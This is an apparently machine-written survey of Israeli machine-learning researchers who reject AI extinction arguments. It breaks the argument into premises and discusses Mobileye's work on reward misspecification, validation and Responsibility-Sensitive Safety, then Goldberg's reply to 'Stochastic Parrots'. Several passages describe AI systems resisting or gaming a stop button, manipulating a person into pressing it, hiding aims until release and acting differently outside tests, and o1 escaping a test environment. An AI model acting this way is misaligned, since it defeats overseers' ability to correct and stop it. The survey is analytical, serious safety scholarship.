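# Israeli machine-learning researchers who publicly reject AI extinction arguments

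## The extinction argument and five ways to reject it

Since 2017, several Israeli professors and company founders in machine learning have said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to wipe out humanity, or that the question distracts from more immediate problems. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. These critics reject the *extinction argument*, or "AI doom" for short, which is the claim that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Its defenders include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit.

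The Israeli critics object for different reasons. Some doubt that machines will become capable enough to cause extinction. Others accept the danger in principle but think engineers can deal with it, and still others worry more about different harms. Breaking the argument into parts makes it possible to see who disagrees with what.

### Language models, learning from experience and agents

Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm changes those strengths when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), and nobody writes the rules the network ends up with.

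A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of that training is *learning from experience* (reinforcement learning), which works by trial, error and reward. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described the stages to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in late 2025, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. After text prediction, developers train the model towards answers that people rate with a thumbs up. The model then writes long chains of reasoning about puzzles, and the training strengthens whatever produced the chains that reached a solution. An objection to text prediction therefore does not necessarily apply to a model that has also learned from reward.

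An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools such as a web browser. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans, at everything or within a stated field.

### The argument in five premises

Writers divide the extinction argument into different numbers of steps. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six. This section uses five, which is enough to tell the objections apart.

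1. AI comes to exceed people in the abilities that bring power, such as science and strategy.
2. The AI pursues goals.
3. Those goals differ from ours.
4. People cannot correct the AI or stop it.
5. The result is fatal for everyone.

In support of premise 1, MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the argument, notes that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player, and that a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. These facts make it odd to suppose that progress must stop at the human level, though they don't prove that a machine could run a laboratory. MIRI also expects a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, but Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that the loop is "not central at all"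 to his case. The premise may not even require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, and strategic competition with them ending in destruction.

Premise 2 does not require an AI to have feelings or wishes. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent spoils them and never goes easy on anyone. Soares argues that today's chatbots fail at long tasks for the same reason they seem to have no drive of their own, so training that fixes one weakness will fix the other. He cites a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to steal secret files from several servers, one of which the testers had failed to start. The model broke out of the test environment, started the server and made it output the file. Mounk objected that the model was still doing the job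 its testers had set, but in a way they had not foreseen. That seems right, so the episode supports premise 2 but hardly supports premise 3.

The gap in premise 3 between what a system pursues and what its makers want is called *misalignment*. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. This thesis concerns only what is possible, and the likelihood of misalignment depends on how developers build these systems. MIRI argues that training selects for behavior and doesn't determine the inner goal. Soares often compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who eat ice cream and use birth control.

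Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, raised the obvious objection with Soares, that each generation of models has behaved better than the last. Soares replied that models would behave well during training whether they had the right goals or goals that merely overlap with them for now. On this view, only unusual cases can distinguish the two, such as chatbots that feed a user's delusions even though they say, when asked, that nobody should. The reply is logically sound, but a critic may fairly complain that it protects the premise from most of the reassuring evidence. The extinction argument also needs more than a small difference in goals. Katja Grace sets out the case in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before listing its gaps, and in her version the machines aim at outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe".

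Premise 4 rests on a claim that sounds strange at first, which is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Bostrom's reasoning needs no survival instinct, and simple arithmetic captures it. Let *p* be the chance that the system reaches its goal if it keeps running, *q* the chance that the goal comes about anyway after a shutdown, and *s* the chance of a shutdown. The overall chance of success is then

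(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq* = *p* − *s*(*p* − *q*).

If a system is more likely to achieve its goal when it keeps running (*p*) than when it is shut down (*q*), lowering the risk of shutdown (*s*) raises its chance of success. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, cutting *s* from 50% to 10% raises that chance from 50% to 82%, whether the goal is to cure cancer or to compute digits of pi. Similar reasoning gives the system a reason to resist a change to its goal, because a system with a new goal would do little to achieve its current one.

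This reason to resist disappears if resisting would hinder the system's goals more than help them, and it matters little to a system that does not plan ahead. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would let its goals change, for instance to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Soares adds that resistance could also come from training, because a model that learns to get around nearly every obstacle will tend to treat its operators as another obstacle unless it is taught to make an exception for them. He considers such an exception possible but "unnatural".

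*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing it, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. Soares agrees that people could still shut AI down, but he expects this to get harder as computer chips spread. He also thinks a clever enough system would hide its aims until it was strong.

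For premise 5, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with unrelated goals would, even without malice, take the sunlight, water and food that people live on, and would have reason to remove anyone able to build a rival machine. An economist might object that the strong still gain by trading with the weak, but MIRI points out that people replaced horses once they had cars. Of the five premises, this one relies most on analogy. Cappelen and colleagues can imagine AI ruling the Earth and leaving people something like a wildlife refuge, and Carlsmith's version of the argument ends with humanity permanently losing power, which does not necessarily mean extinction.

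Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and arrived at about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities, since five steps at 80% each come to 33%, while five at 98% come to 90%.

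Experiments have so far narrowed the range only slightly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as self-preservation and deliberate deception. They rated how well each study measured its property and whether the finding would hold outside the laboratory. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The evidence on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned the other way. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold in real use. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint in AI development, so a bias towards dismissing the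 danger is unlikely. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that newer ones may differ.

### Five kinds of rejection

A critic who thinks the conclusion false has to deny at least one premise. Many critics are doing something else.

| Kind | Claim | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines will not get there soon | 1 |
| Agency | Models have no goals | 2 |
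| Control | Engineering or a human advantage keeps people in charge | 3 or 4 |
| Priority | Present harms matter more | None |
| Motive | The warnings serve the companies | None |

A capability objection depends on the word "soon", but Premise 1 gives no date. Cappelen and colleagues list the usual grounds for expecting a plateau, including that larger language models may never learn to plan and that the supply of human text may run out. They point out that such obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years. Someone who says "not in my lifetime" may be right without refuting the argument for later generations. An objection with a date is also the easiest kind to check, because progress can disprove it.

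The agency objection is based on the fact that a language model produces text when someone prompts it and otherwise does nothing. But even if the network itself may have no goals, a developer can build an agent around it that works towards a goal for hours. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that plan, so the objection is more reliable as a description of a particular model than as a forecast.

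People who raise the control objection concede the most to the extinction argument. They may deny premise 3 by saying that engineers can give a machine acceptable goals, or premise 4 by saying that people can watch it and switch it off in time. Either way, they accept that a careless design could be dangerous, and in that respect they are closer to MIRI than to people who find the whole idea absurd. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can work indefinitely, because it depends on fallible tools and would have to hold for thousands of years. They also list a ban on powerful AI as a way to survive. A ban would block premise 1, but it is a remedy for people who believe the argument, including MIRI, which wants one.

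Objections about priorities or motives do not refute any of the five premises. Extinction could be likely even if every company that warned of it did so to impress investors. Critics often combine the two objections, as in the "distraction argument" that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct from the press in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). According to this argument, talk of extinction raises investment and lets executives steer policy, and so draws attention away from harms such as biased algorithms. The researchers found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They also noted that academics and others with no company to protect had signed the best-known warning of 2023.

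The priority objection is closer to an argument about danger than the motive objection is, but only because it usually relies on another kind of objection. Anyone who ranks today's harms above the death of everyone must think that death improbable, far off or impossible to prevent. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, refers to extinction "in the distant future", and the word "distant" implies a view about premise 1.

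Some rejections fit none of the five. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She disputes premise 3 without appealing to engineering. The investor Marc Andreessen, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, objects that the argument is not science because it makes no testable prediction.

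### Israel and the rule for who counts

Israel's machine-learning field is small, and its universities and companies overlap. The main academic centers are the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Tel Aviv University, the Technion in Haifa, the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot and Bar-Ilan University near Tel Aviv. Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University, co-founded Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in 1999. In 2017 he started AI21 Labs, a developer of language models in Tel Aviv, with Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other foreign companies run research offices in Israel, and some professors divide their time between a university and a company. The motive objection can therefore also apply to the person who makes it, because an Israeli founder who thinks the warnings are self-serving may also have a commercial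 interest in AI.

A *public skeptic* is a researcher or founder who has said on the record that the extinction argument is wrong, far-fetched or a poor priority. Staying silent or not signing an open letter does not count. The label applies as of the date of the statement, since people change their minds. One person may raise several kinds of objection at once.

This report separately counts *émigré researchers*, who are from Israel by birth or training but now work mainly abroad. Their colleagues and employers are foreign, so their opinions are weak evidence of what people in Haifa or Jerusalem think, and including them could skew the results in either direction. Ilya Sutskever, who grew up in Jerusalem and made his career in Canada and the United States, is among the scientists MIRI names as signatories of that 2023 warning. Shoham taught at Stanford for decades but counts as Israeli because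 he later came to AI21.

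## 2017–2023: Mobileye's founders treat misalignment as an engineering problem

Shashua wrote the earliest texts in this history at Mobileye with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University who joined the company in 2010, and their colleague Shaked Shammah. The three concede a good deal to the extinction argument. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), they hold that nobody knows how to control a machine with general intelligence and that no such machine is close. They also think that a smaller version of the problem can already turn up in cars and chatbots, and they try to solve that version.

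Shalev-Shwartz also turned the argument into a talk, with an undated slide deck titled *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*. A later deck, *4 AI revolutions in AI happened in the last 4 years*, repeats most of those slides alongside Mobileye's work on safe driving. It cites papers up to February 2023.

### The cauldron and the stop button

Their opening example comes from the film *Fantasia*. An engineer gives a robot a reward of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The robot floods the workplace, because adding water always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron counts as full. The engineer would have been content with a cauldron 99.9% full, but the reward doesn't reflect that.

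Shalev-Shwartz considers three versions of the obvious remedy, a stop button. Pressing an ordinary button would keep the robot from its reward, so the robot may prevent people from pressing it. If the engineer adds a large reward for the button being pressed, the robot presses it. If the engineer then forbids the robot to touch the button, it manipulates a person into pressing it. He concludes that the problem is "unsolvable for AGI".

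This is a small-scale version of premise 4 of the extinction argument. Suppose the robot expects a reward of *e* if it carries on and *r* if the button is pressed. If *r* is smaller than *e*, the robot has a reason to prevent a press, and if *r* is larger, it has a reason to press the button itself or get someone else to do it. The robot is indifferent to the button only when the two rewards are exactly equal, a case Shalev-Shwartz leaves out. That case wouldn't help much, because the engineer would have to keep the rewards equal as the robot's prospects changed, and an indifferent robot would have no reason to keep the button working.

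Three failed designs don't prove that every design must fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on earlier researchers for the general result, and they call the wider task of matching a reward to human wishes "an open problem" rather than an unsolvable one.

Right after the verdict, Shalev-Shwartz asks the audience whether they are scared and says that "Most AI researchers are not scared", though he cites no survey. He explains that researchers think the problem arises only with AGI and that narrow systems are not dangerous. The 2020 paper is harsher, complaining that practitioners either don't know about the alignment problem or "do not seem to care". It attributes this partly to the impossibility of predicting when AGI will arrive, if it ever does, and partly to literature that confuses dangers peculiar to AI with side effects that any technology can have.

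Shalev-Shwartz uses the remark to introduce a disagreement, not to reassure. On his next slide, he says the alignment problem already matters for today's technology. The remark is also dated. In November 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, warned of "huge dangers" in a CBS News interview, and Tom's Hardware reported that a departing safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Neither the slide nor these two experts' warnings establish what most researchers think.

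### A reward that leaves out the passengers

The authors saw neither of the two main kinds of machine learning as a path to AGI. Systems that learned from data had beaten people on narrow tests, but they needed enormous numbers of examples and much expert design. Systems that learned from experience had succeeded mainly in games, where a simulator contains all the rules. "So it seems that AGI is not around the corner any time soon", they wrote in 2020.

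They worried that a company could combine the two kinds of learning, using data to build a product that is good but not superb, then releasing it and letting it keep learning from reward in the real world. They stressed that this would take no scientific leap.

Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars. The company wants the cars to be safe, useful and comfortable, so it adds up three rewards with suitable weights:

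*R* = *c*₁ × safety + *c*₂ × usefulness + *c*₃ × comfort.

Suppose the reward for a fleet of self-driving cars combines three sensible-sounding terms. Safety is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise, usefulness falls as a car drops below the legal speed, and comfort falls with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The designers forgot to include that people want to use the service. One day every car stops, the confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and set off along the highway at exactly the legal speed. This satisfies the reward because there are no accidents, there is almost no jerk, and nobody is inside to interfere.

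The authors call this a bug that could ruin public confidence, not a catastrophe. Adding a reward term for carrying passengers would fix it, but they argue that a strong enough optimizer will find some other gap, however many obvious terms the designers add. They cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such optimizers exist. The comparison overrates the cars, because AlphaGo Zero could play unlimited games in a perfect simulator, while the cars would have to stumble on a plan whose first step, stopping dead, reduces their reward. The scenario shows that the reward as written has the wrong optimum, but not whether a real fleet would ever find it.

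Their other example, from April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, has held up better. In it, a company trains a chatbot on masses of web text, releases it to hundreds of millions of people, and then rewards it for making them happy. The chatbot may learn that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and steer its conversations towards a life of carelessness and fun. People might not notice for a generation.

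### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if "misalignment" covers every bad outcome that nobody intended, then every technology is unsafe and the word is useless. Such outcomes are much older than AI. Cattle farming adds methane to the atmosphere, and the combustion engine changed the climate. A fleet of robot taxis that works perfectly could still put drivers out of work and cause unrest. The researchers therefore distinguish between kinds of misalignment.

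*Strategic misalignment* occurs when a system deliberately changes the world to raise its reward, against its makers' wishes. "Deliberately" here means that the change happens during the optimization and that the optimization favors it. The system doesn't need to have an inner life. The cars that empty themselves are an example.

*Agnostic misalignment* occurs when the system treats the world as given during training and its later use causes harm. The authors say Netflix trained its recommendation system only to model what viewers like, and binge viewing followed. In their view, agnostic harm can be catastrophic, but people already face the same kind of harm from engines and cows. In the slides, Shalev-Shwartz adds that the only sure way to avoid it is to stop progress.

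The distinction is useful because it separates a machine that works against people from one that people use unwisely. In practice, some systems fall between the two, such as a recommendation system that a company retrains every night on viewing habits the system has shaped.

### Why data is safe and experience is risky

The authors' claim about safety comes down to a difference between two optimization problems.

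- Learning from data: choose a rule *h* that minimizes the average error on examples from a fixed distribution *D*.
- Learning from experience: choose a policy *π* that maximizes the average reward over sequences of events from a distribution *P*(*π*).

In the first problem, nothing the learner does affects *D*. A program that mislabels a photograph of a cat does not change which photograph comes next. In the second, events depend on the policy, so the learner earns more reward by changing what happens in the world. This is usually the goal, since a car cannot drive anywhere without changing its surroundings.

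The paper's first theorem states that learning from data is never strategic. The proof introduces an *alignment verifier*, an imaginary judge that marks any sequence of world states as acceptable or not. The verifier evaluates only the states, not the learner's answers. Since the answers don't change the states, every rule the learner could adopt gets the same mark, and that mark is "acceptable" if the original data were acceptable.

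The proof is valid, but it is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It shows that a learner of this kind gains nothing by manipulating the world while it trains, but not that its answers are true or that nobody will build them into something dangerous. A language model that has learned from data how people deceive each other can produce deceptive text, and an agent built around it can send that text to someone. "Safe" in this sense also doesn't mean reliable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, observe that systems trained this way often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal gains.

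The paper proposes two precautions for learning from experience. The first is a *buffered environment*, a simulator that stands between the learner and the world, so the learner can change the simulated streets without affecting real ones. The second is a *human validator*, a person who watches the finished policy act in the simulator and judges whether each run is acceptable.

A second theorem gives the number of runs to watch. Let *δ* be the largest share of bad runs that the company will tolerate and *ν* the risk it will accept of passing a worse system by luck. The person must then see at least

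log(1/*ν*) / *δ*

random runs and find nothing wrong with any of them. If the company tolerates one bad run in 1,000 and accepts a 1% risk of error, that comes to about 4,600 clean runs. This is feasible for a simulator. It is not acceptable on real roads, as the authors point out, because the test runs could themselves do harm.

All of this depends on the validator recognizing a bad run on sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the failure of that assumption the *Matrix problem*, after the film in which people live in a simulated world without knowing it. In their chatbot example, if the simulator has no variable for intelligence, a person can watch thousands of cheerful conversations and never see that the users are becoming duller. They compare this to a theory that lead in Roman pipes and pots slowly dulled the empire's rulers, a connection that people made only centuries later. The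 formula still returns 4,600, but that many clean runs are no evidence of safety when the validator can't see the fault. They leave to future work the questions of when the assumption holds and what to do when it doesn't.

They don't discuss a gap that matters more to MIRI's side, which is that the theorem covers only behavior inside the simulator. A system able to tell a test from the real thing could pass every run and behave differently after release. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who trained at the Weizmann Institute and counts here as an émigré, mentions this worry in his 2023 blog post *Thoughts on AI safety* as one that other researchers had raised. Under the 2020 definitions, such a system would pass as non-strategic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class any harm that appears only outside the simulator as a butterfly effect or malicious use, neither of which they regard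 as an AI problem. This classification works for lost taxi jobs, but it misclassifies harm from a machine that hides its aims until release, which is the central case of the extinction argument.

### A stop button that works: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The model for this approach was work on self-driving car safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a way to show that a self-driving car is safe without relying on the usual method of counting miles driven. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the researchers assumed that the public would demand a machine a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

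They also distrusted simulators, because checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. A new driving policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion. Both complaints apply to their own 2020 proposal. If at most one run in a billion may be bad, their formula requires 4.6 billion clean runs, and a person has to watch every one. The human validator therefore suits cases where an occasional failure is bearable, which excludes extinction.

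What they offered in 2017 was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that turns the legal "duty of care" into mathematics. There are five common-sense rules, among them not to cut in recklessly and to be careful where visibility is poor. The simplest is not to hit the car in front. Write *v* for the speed of the rear car, *w* for the speed of the front car, *t* for the rear car's response time, *a* for the most it may accelerate during that time, *b* for the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* for the most the front car may brake. The safe following distance is then

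*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative.

The formula describes the worst case that the assumptions allow. The front car brakes at the maximum allowed rate, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes at the minimum required rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

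Suppose two cars are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time, then brakes at its minimum of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². The rear car travels 25 + 1 meters before braking and 91.1 meters while braking, and the front car travels 39.1 meters before stopping, so the safe distance is about 78 meters.

Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make the "proper response", braking by at least *b* once the response time is over and continuing until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. A car that has not yet set off is safe. Whenever a situation becomes dangerous, it was safe a moment before, so the car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves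 that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

The design bears directly on the stop button because its guarantee doesn't rest on understanding the driving policy. In the later slides, Shalev-Shwartz notes that the car can use any policy, even an extremely complicated one, as long as the proper response overrides it when the situation is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put the guarantee outside the network, in a few lines of arithmetic, which suits their view of neural networks. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they argued that there is no way to guarantee a fully neural system against a "lapse of judgement".

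This stop button works. The deck then turns to the cauldron, and the next slide, headed "Safety net? 'Stop' button?", repeats the claim that the problem is unsolvable for AGI. The slides don't explain why a stop button works in the first case but not for AGI, though the assumptions behind the formula largely explain the difference.

The most delicate assumption is the limit on how hard the front car can brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 31 meters instead of 39, and in the worst case the 78-meter gap is about 8 meters too short. The researchers acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. It would hold if the system treated every car ahead as stationary, but the required gap would then grow to 117 meters in the example, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the braking limit because it involves a tradeoff between safety and usefulness.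 The guarantee is only that the car will not *cause* an accident, since a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if a neighbor swerves into it. It also covers only driving decisions, with separate methods for perception errors and faulty hardware.

Open-ended AI has hardly any of this. Everyone can recognize a collision, and two speeds and a distance are enough to predict one. Nobody has a similar short list of quantities for predicting when people will lose control of an AI system. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, so a regulator can set a maximum, but there is no known limit on how persuasive a machine could be or how many ways it could find into a computer network. The induction also needs a safe state to start from. A parked car is safe, but switching off an AI that runs a hospital's systems may do harm, and switching off one copy of a program leaves the others running.

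Above all, the formula assumes that other drivers are careless at worst. The driver in front isn't looking for loopholes in the rule, and the car's own software can't persuade an engineer not to use the override. The third stop button fails because an AGI could persuade the engineer.

Some researchers still want such guarantees. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. It looks for safety mechanisms with explicit assumptions and provable guarantees. It shares the 2017 objection to counting miles, which is that testing finds failures but cannot establish that whole classes of them are absent. Cryptography is a better precedent than driving in one respect, because cryptographers have always assumed an intelligent opponent. So far, RESI has described a research program but has produced nothing comparable to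 the 78-meter figure.

### Today's models under the 2020 test

In 2023 one could still think that language models fell mostly on the safe side of the line. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described the usual two stages of training, text prediction followed by rewards for answers that people prefer. It was unclear how much the second stage mattered. In *Thoughts on AI safety*, Barak compared about 100 billion pieces of text in the first stage of one Anthropic model with about 100,000 human judgments in the second. He reasoned that if the amount of data is what matters, reward training is merely the "cherry on top" and a model's intelligence comes from text.

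There was also a technical reason for calm. In its simplest form, this training gives the model a prompt from a fixed list, scores a single answer, and moves on. The answer has no effect on the next prompt, so the process is more like learning from data than operating a fleet of cars.

Neither point applies well to the models of 2026. Brodsky notes in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview with Andrew Barto, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning, that the method now drives the reasoning abilities of large language models. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), an interview of December 2, Shashua said that the AI giants rely primarily on it. An agent that spends hours editing files and running programs also changes its surroundings at every step, which is the property that made learning from experience risky.

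The leading models belong to the risky class by the researchers' own criterion. The 2020 paper describes training such a system in the real world as "not safe categorically". Developers can fairly answer that much of the training takes place on puzzles and practice computers, which amounts to a buffered environment, but safety then depends on whether the two precautions hold.

The buffer is weaker than a driving simulator because an AI agent may get out of it, which a simulated car cannot do. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment in the hacking exercise that Soares describes, and agents have worked around restrictions in later cases. The human validator also faces what Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion, calls a "verification burden", according to Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026). People may need months or years to check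 a complex result that a model produces in seconds. Checking will get harder as models choose methods that people would not. Of a recent proof by Anthropic's Claude, Shashua told Globes, "It never would have occurred to a human mathematician" to use the tools that Claude chose. Mathematicians can still check such a proof line by line, but the Matrix problem returns with a surprising business strategy or way of keeping users happy, because people cannot check those the same way.

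Because these models belong to the risky class, the 2020 theorem doesn't show that they are safe, and anyone who calls them safe needs another argument. Belonging to the class doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

### How much of the extinction argument they accept

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree with MIRI surprisingly often on the five premises. On premise 2, they take it for granted that the system pursues a goal, because a system that learns from reward has one by construction. They hold that a strong optimizer will find a loophole in any reward people write, which is close to premise 3, though MIRI also doubts that training instills the written goal at all. On premise 4, they are as pessimistic as anyone and hold that the stop button fails.

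They disagree with MIRI on premise 1, raising a capability objection about how soon AGI will arrive. They wrote that there were "good reasons" to place the dangers of AGI far in the future, and also that nobody could predict when it would come. They don't discuss premise 5. They mention a technology that could "cause havoc on an epic scale", but the outcomes in their worked examples are empty cars and a duller population.

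The Mobileye authors set out to specify which forms of machine learning should be banned from real-world use until researchers solve the open problems. They also call for a digital counterpart to the Declaration of Helsinki, the code of ethics for medical research on humans. Unlike MIRI, which would ban the most powerful AI, they would bar only a way of training it. Shashua was still raising the concern in September 2023, when he closed a lecture in Shanghai with what Mobileye's *Shanghai Jiaotong University Names Prof. Amnon Shashua Honorary Professor* (2023) calls "the pressing issue of AI alignment".

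In these texts, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are public skeptics only in a narrow sense. In 2020 they thought the danger from AGI was remote, but they never wrote that it was imaginary. Their skepticism relies on AGI being far off, and they have since tried to bring it closer. In 2024 they founded doubleAI, whose mission, according to Mobileye, is "to crack the code of superintelligence".

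## 2021–2023: Yoav Goldberg on what language models lack

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put AGI far in the future partly because learning from data did not seem to lead there. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, had spent years on a narrower question, how far a program can get by predicting text. In January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published an essay explaining where his earlier answer had been wrong and what he thought language models still lacked.

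A staff page at Bar-Ilan University's Gonda Multidisciplinary Brain Research Center, updated in April 2026, still lists Yoav Goldberg as a professor. His homepage and the staff list of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, both list him as research director of the institute's Israeli branch, but neither page is dated, so he may have left that post.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

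Goldberg's earlier essay was a reply to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. The paper was notorious before it appeared. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over it, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021).

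"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" started with carbon emissions. Training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper then turned to training data. OpenAI had collected text to train GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. A model that learns from such text picks up its prejudices.

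"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model sees only the form of language, so it strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot with a random element. Readers take the fluent result for something a person meant. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

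Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of this and recommended reading the paper. His first complaint was that it blamed model size for problems that weren't really about size, because a small model can also be wasteful and can learn racism from bad text just as easily. Some of the largest models in the paper's list needed less computing than smaller ones. He feared that the public would conclude that small models were safe.

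Gebru answered on social media that the paper's definition of model size included the amount of training data. Goldberg added a note the next day saying that this did not resolve his objection. He argued that the paper showed that a large collection of text is not automatically diverse or good, but didn't show that it is worse than a small one of the same quality.

Goldberg was right about prejudice, but he overstated the general point. Bender and colleagues do report a danger that grows with size, because attackers can extract people's personal details more easily from larger models. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay also objected that researchers could use brute force to work out what a model with 100 adjustable numbers was doing, but had no hope of doing so for a model with billions.

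Goldberg's second complaint was political. He read "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as saying that a good model should reflect the world as Emily Bender and her colleagues wished it to be, and he found their wishes North American and left-leaning. He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model of language as people use it. A filter for abusive posts needs to recognize slurs, and a historian may want to measure the prejudice in old newspapers. Several readers replied that the paper listed risks and didn't set rules, and Goldberg accepted in his note that one could read it that way. The readers had a good case, because Bender and her colleagues criticize developers who throw out every web page containing a word from a list of about 400. This also removes writing by gay and transgender people and text that reclaims slurs.

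Neither side was discussing extinction, but the exchange shows how Goldberg differs from critics who reject the extinction argument because they think present harms matter more. He agreed that the harms were real but treated them as separate from the scientific question of what a model can do. In the 2023 essay he listed bias, energy use and unknown effects on society among the "common-yet-boring arguments", which he considered mostly true but beside the point. He replied "So what?" to another claim on the list, that models don't really understand language.

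### From guessing letters to intelligence

In *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) revisits a talk he used to give around 2014 to 2017. The talk centered on a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. Someone picks a text and hides everything after a certain point, and the player tries to guess the next letter in as few tries as possible.

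A language model does nearly the same thing with pieces of words. It gives each possible next piece a probability, and if the piece that actually follows had probability *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits. The penalty is zero if *p* was 1 and about 10 bits if *p* was 1 in 1,000. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

Goldberg argues that playing this game as well as people do, on every possible text, would take human-level intelligence. The hidden text may be the next line of a conversation, the answer to an exam question or a step in a philosophical argument. If the visible part reads "The product of 4,817 and 6,203 is", a player who knows English grammar can tell that a number comes next, but has to multiply to get 29,879,851. To continue a quarrel between two friends, the player has to work out what each of them knows and wants. Since people can write about anything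 they can think about, the player may need any ability that shows up in writing. Goldberg calls the game "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would also solve the rest of AI.

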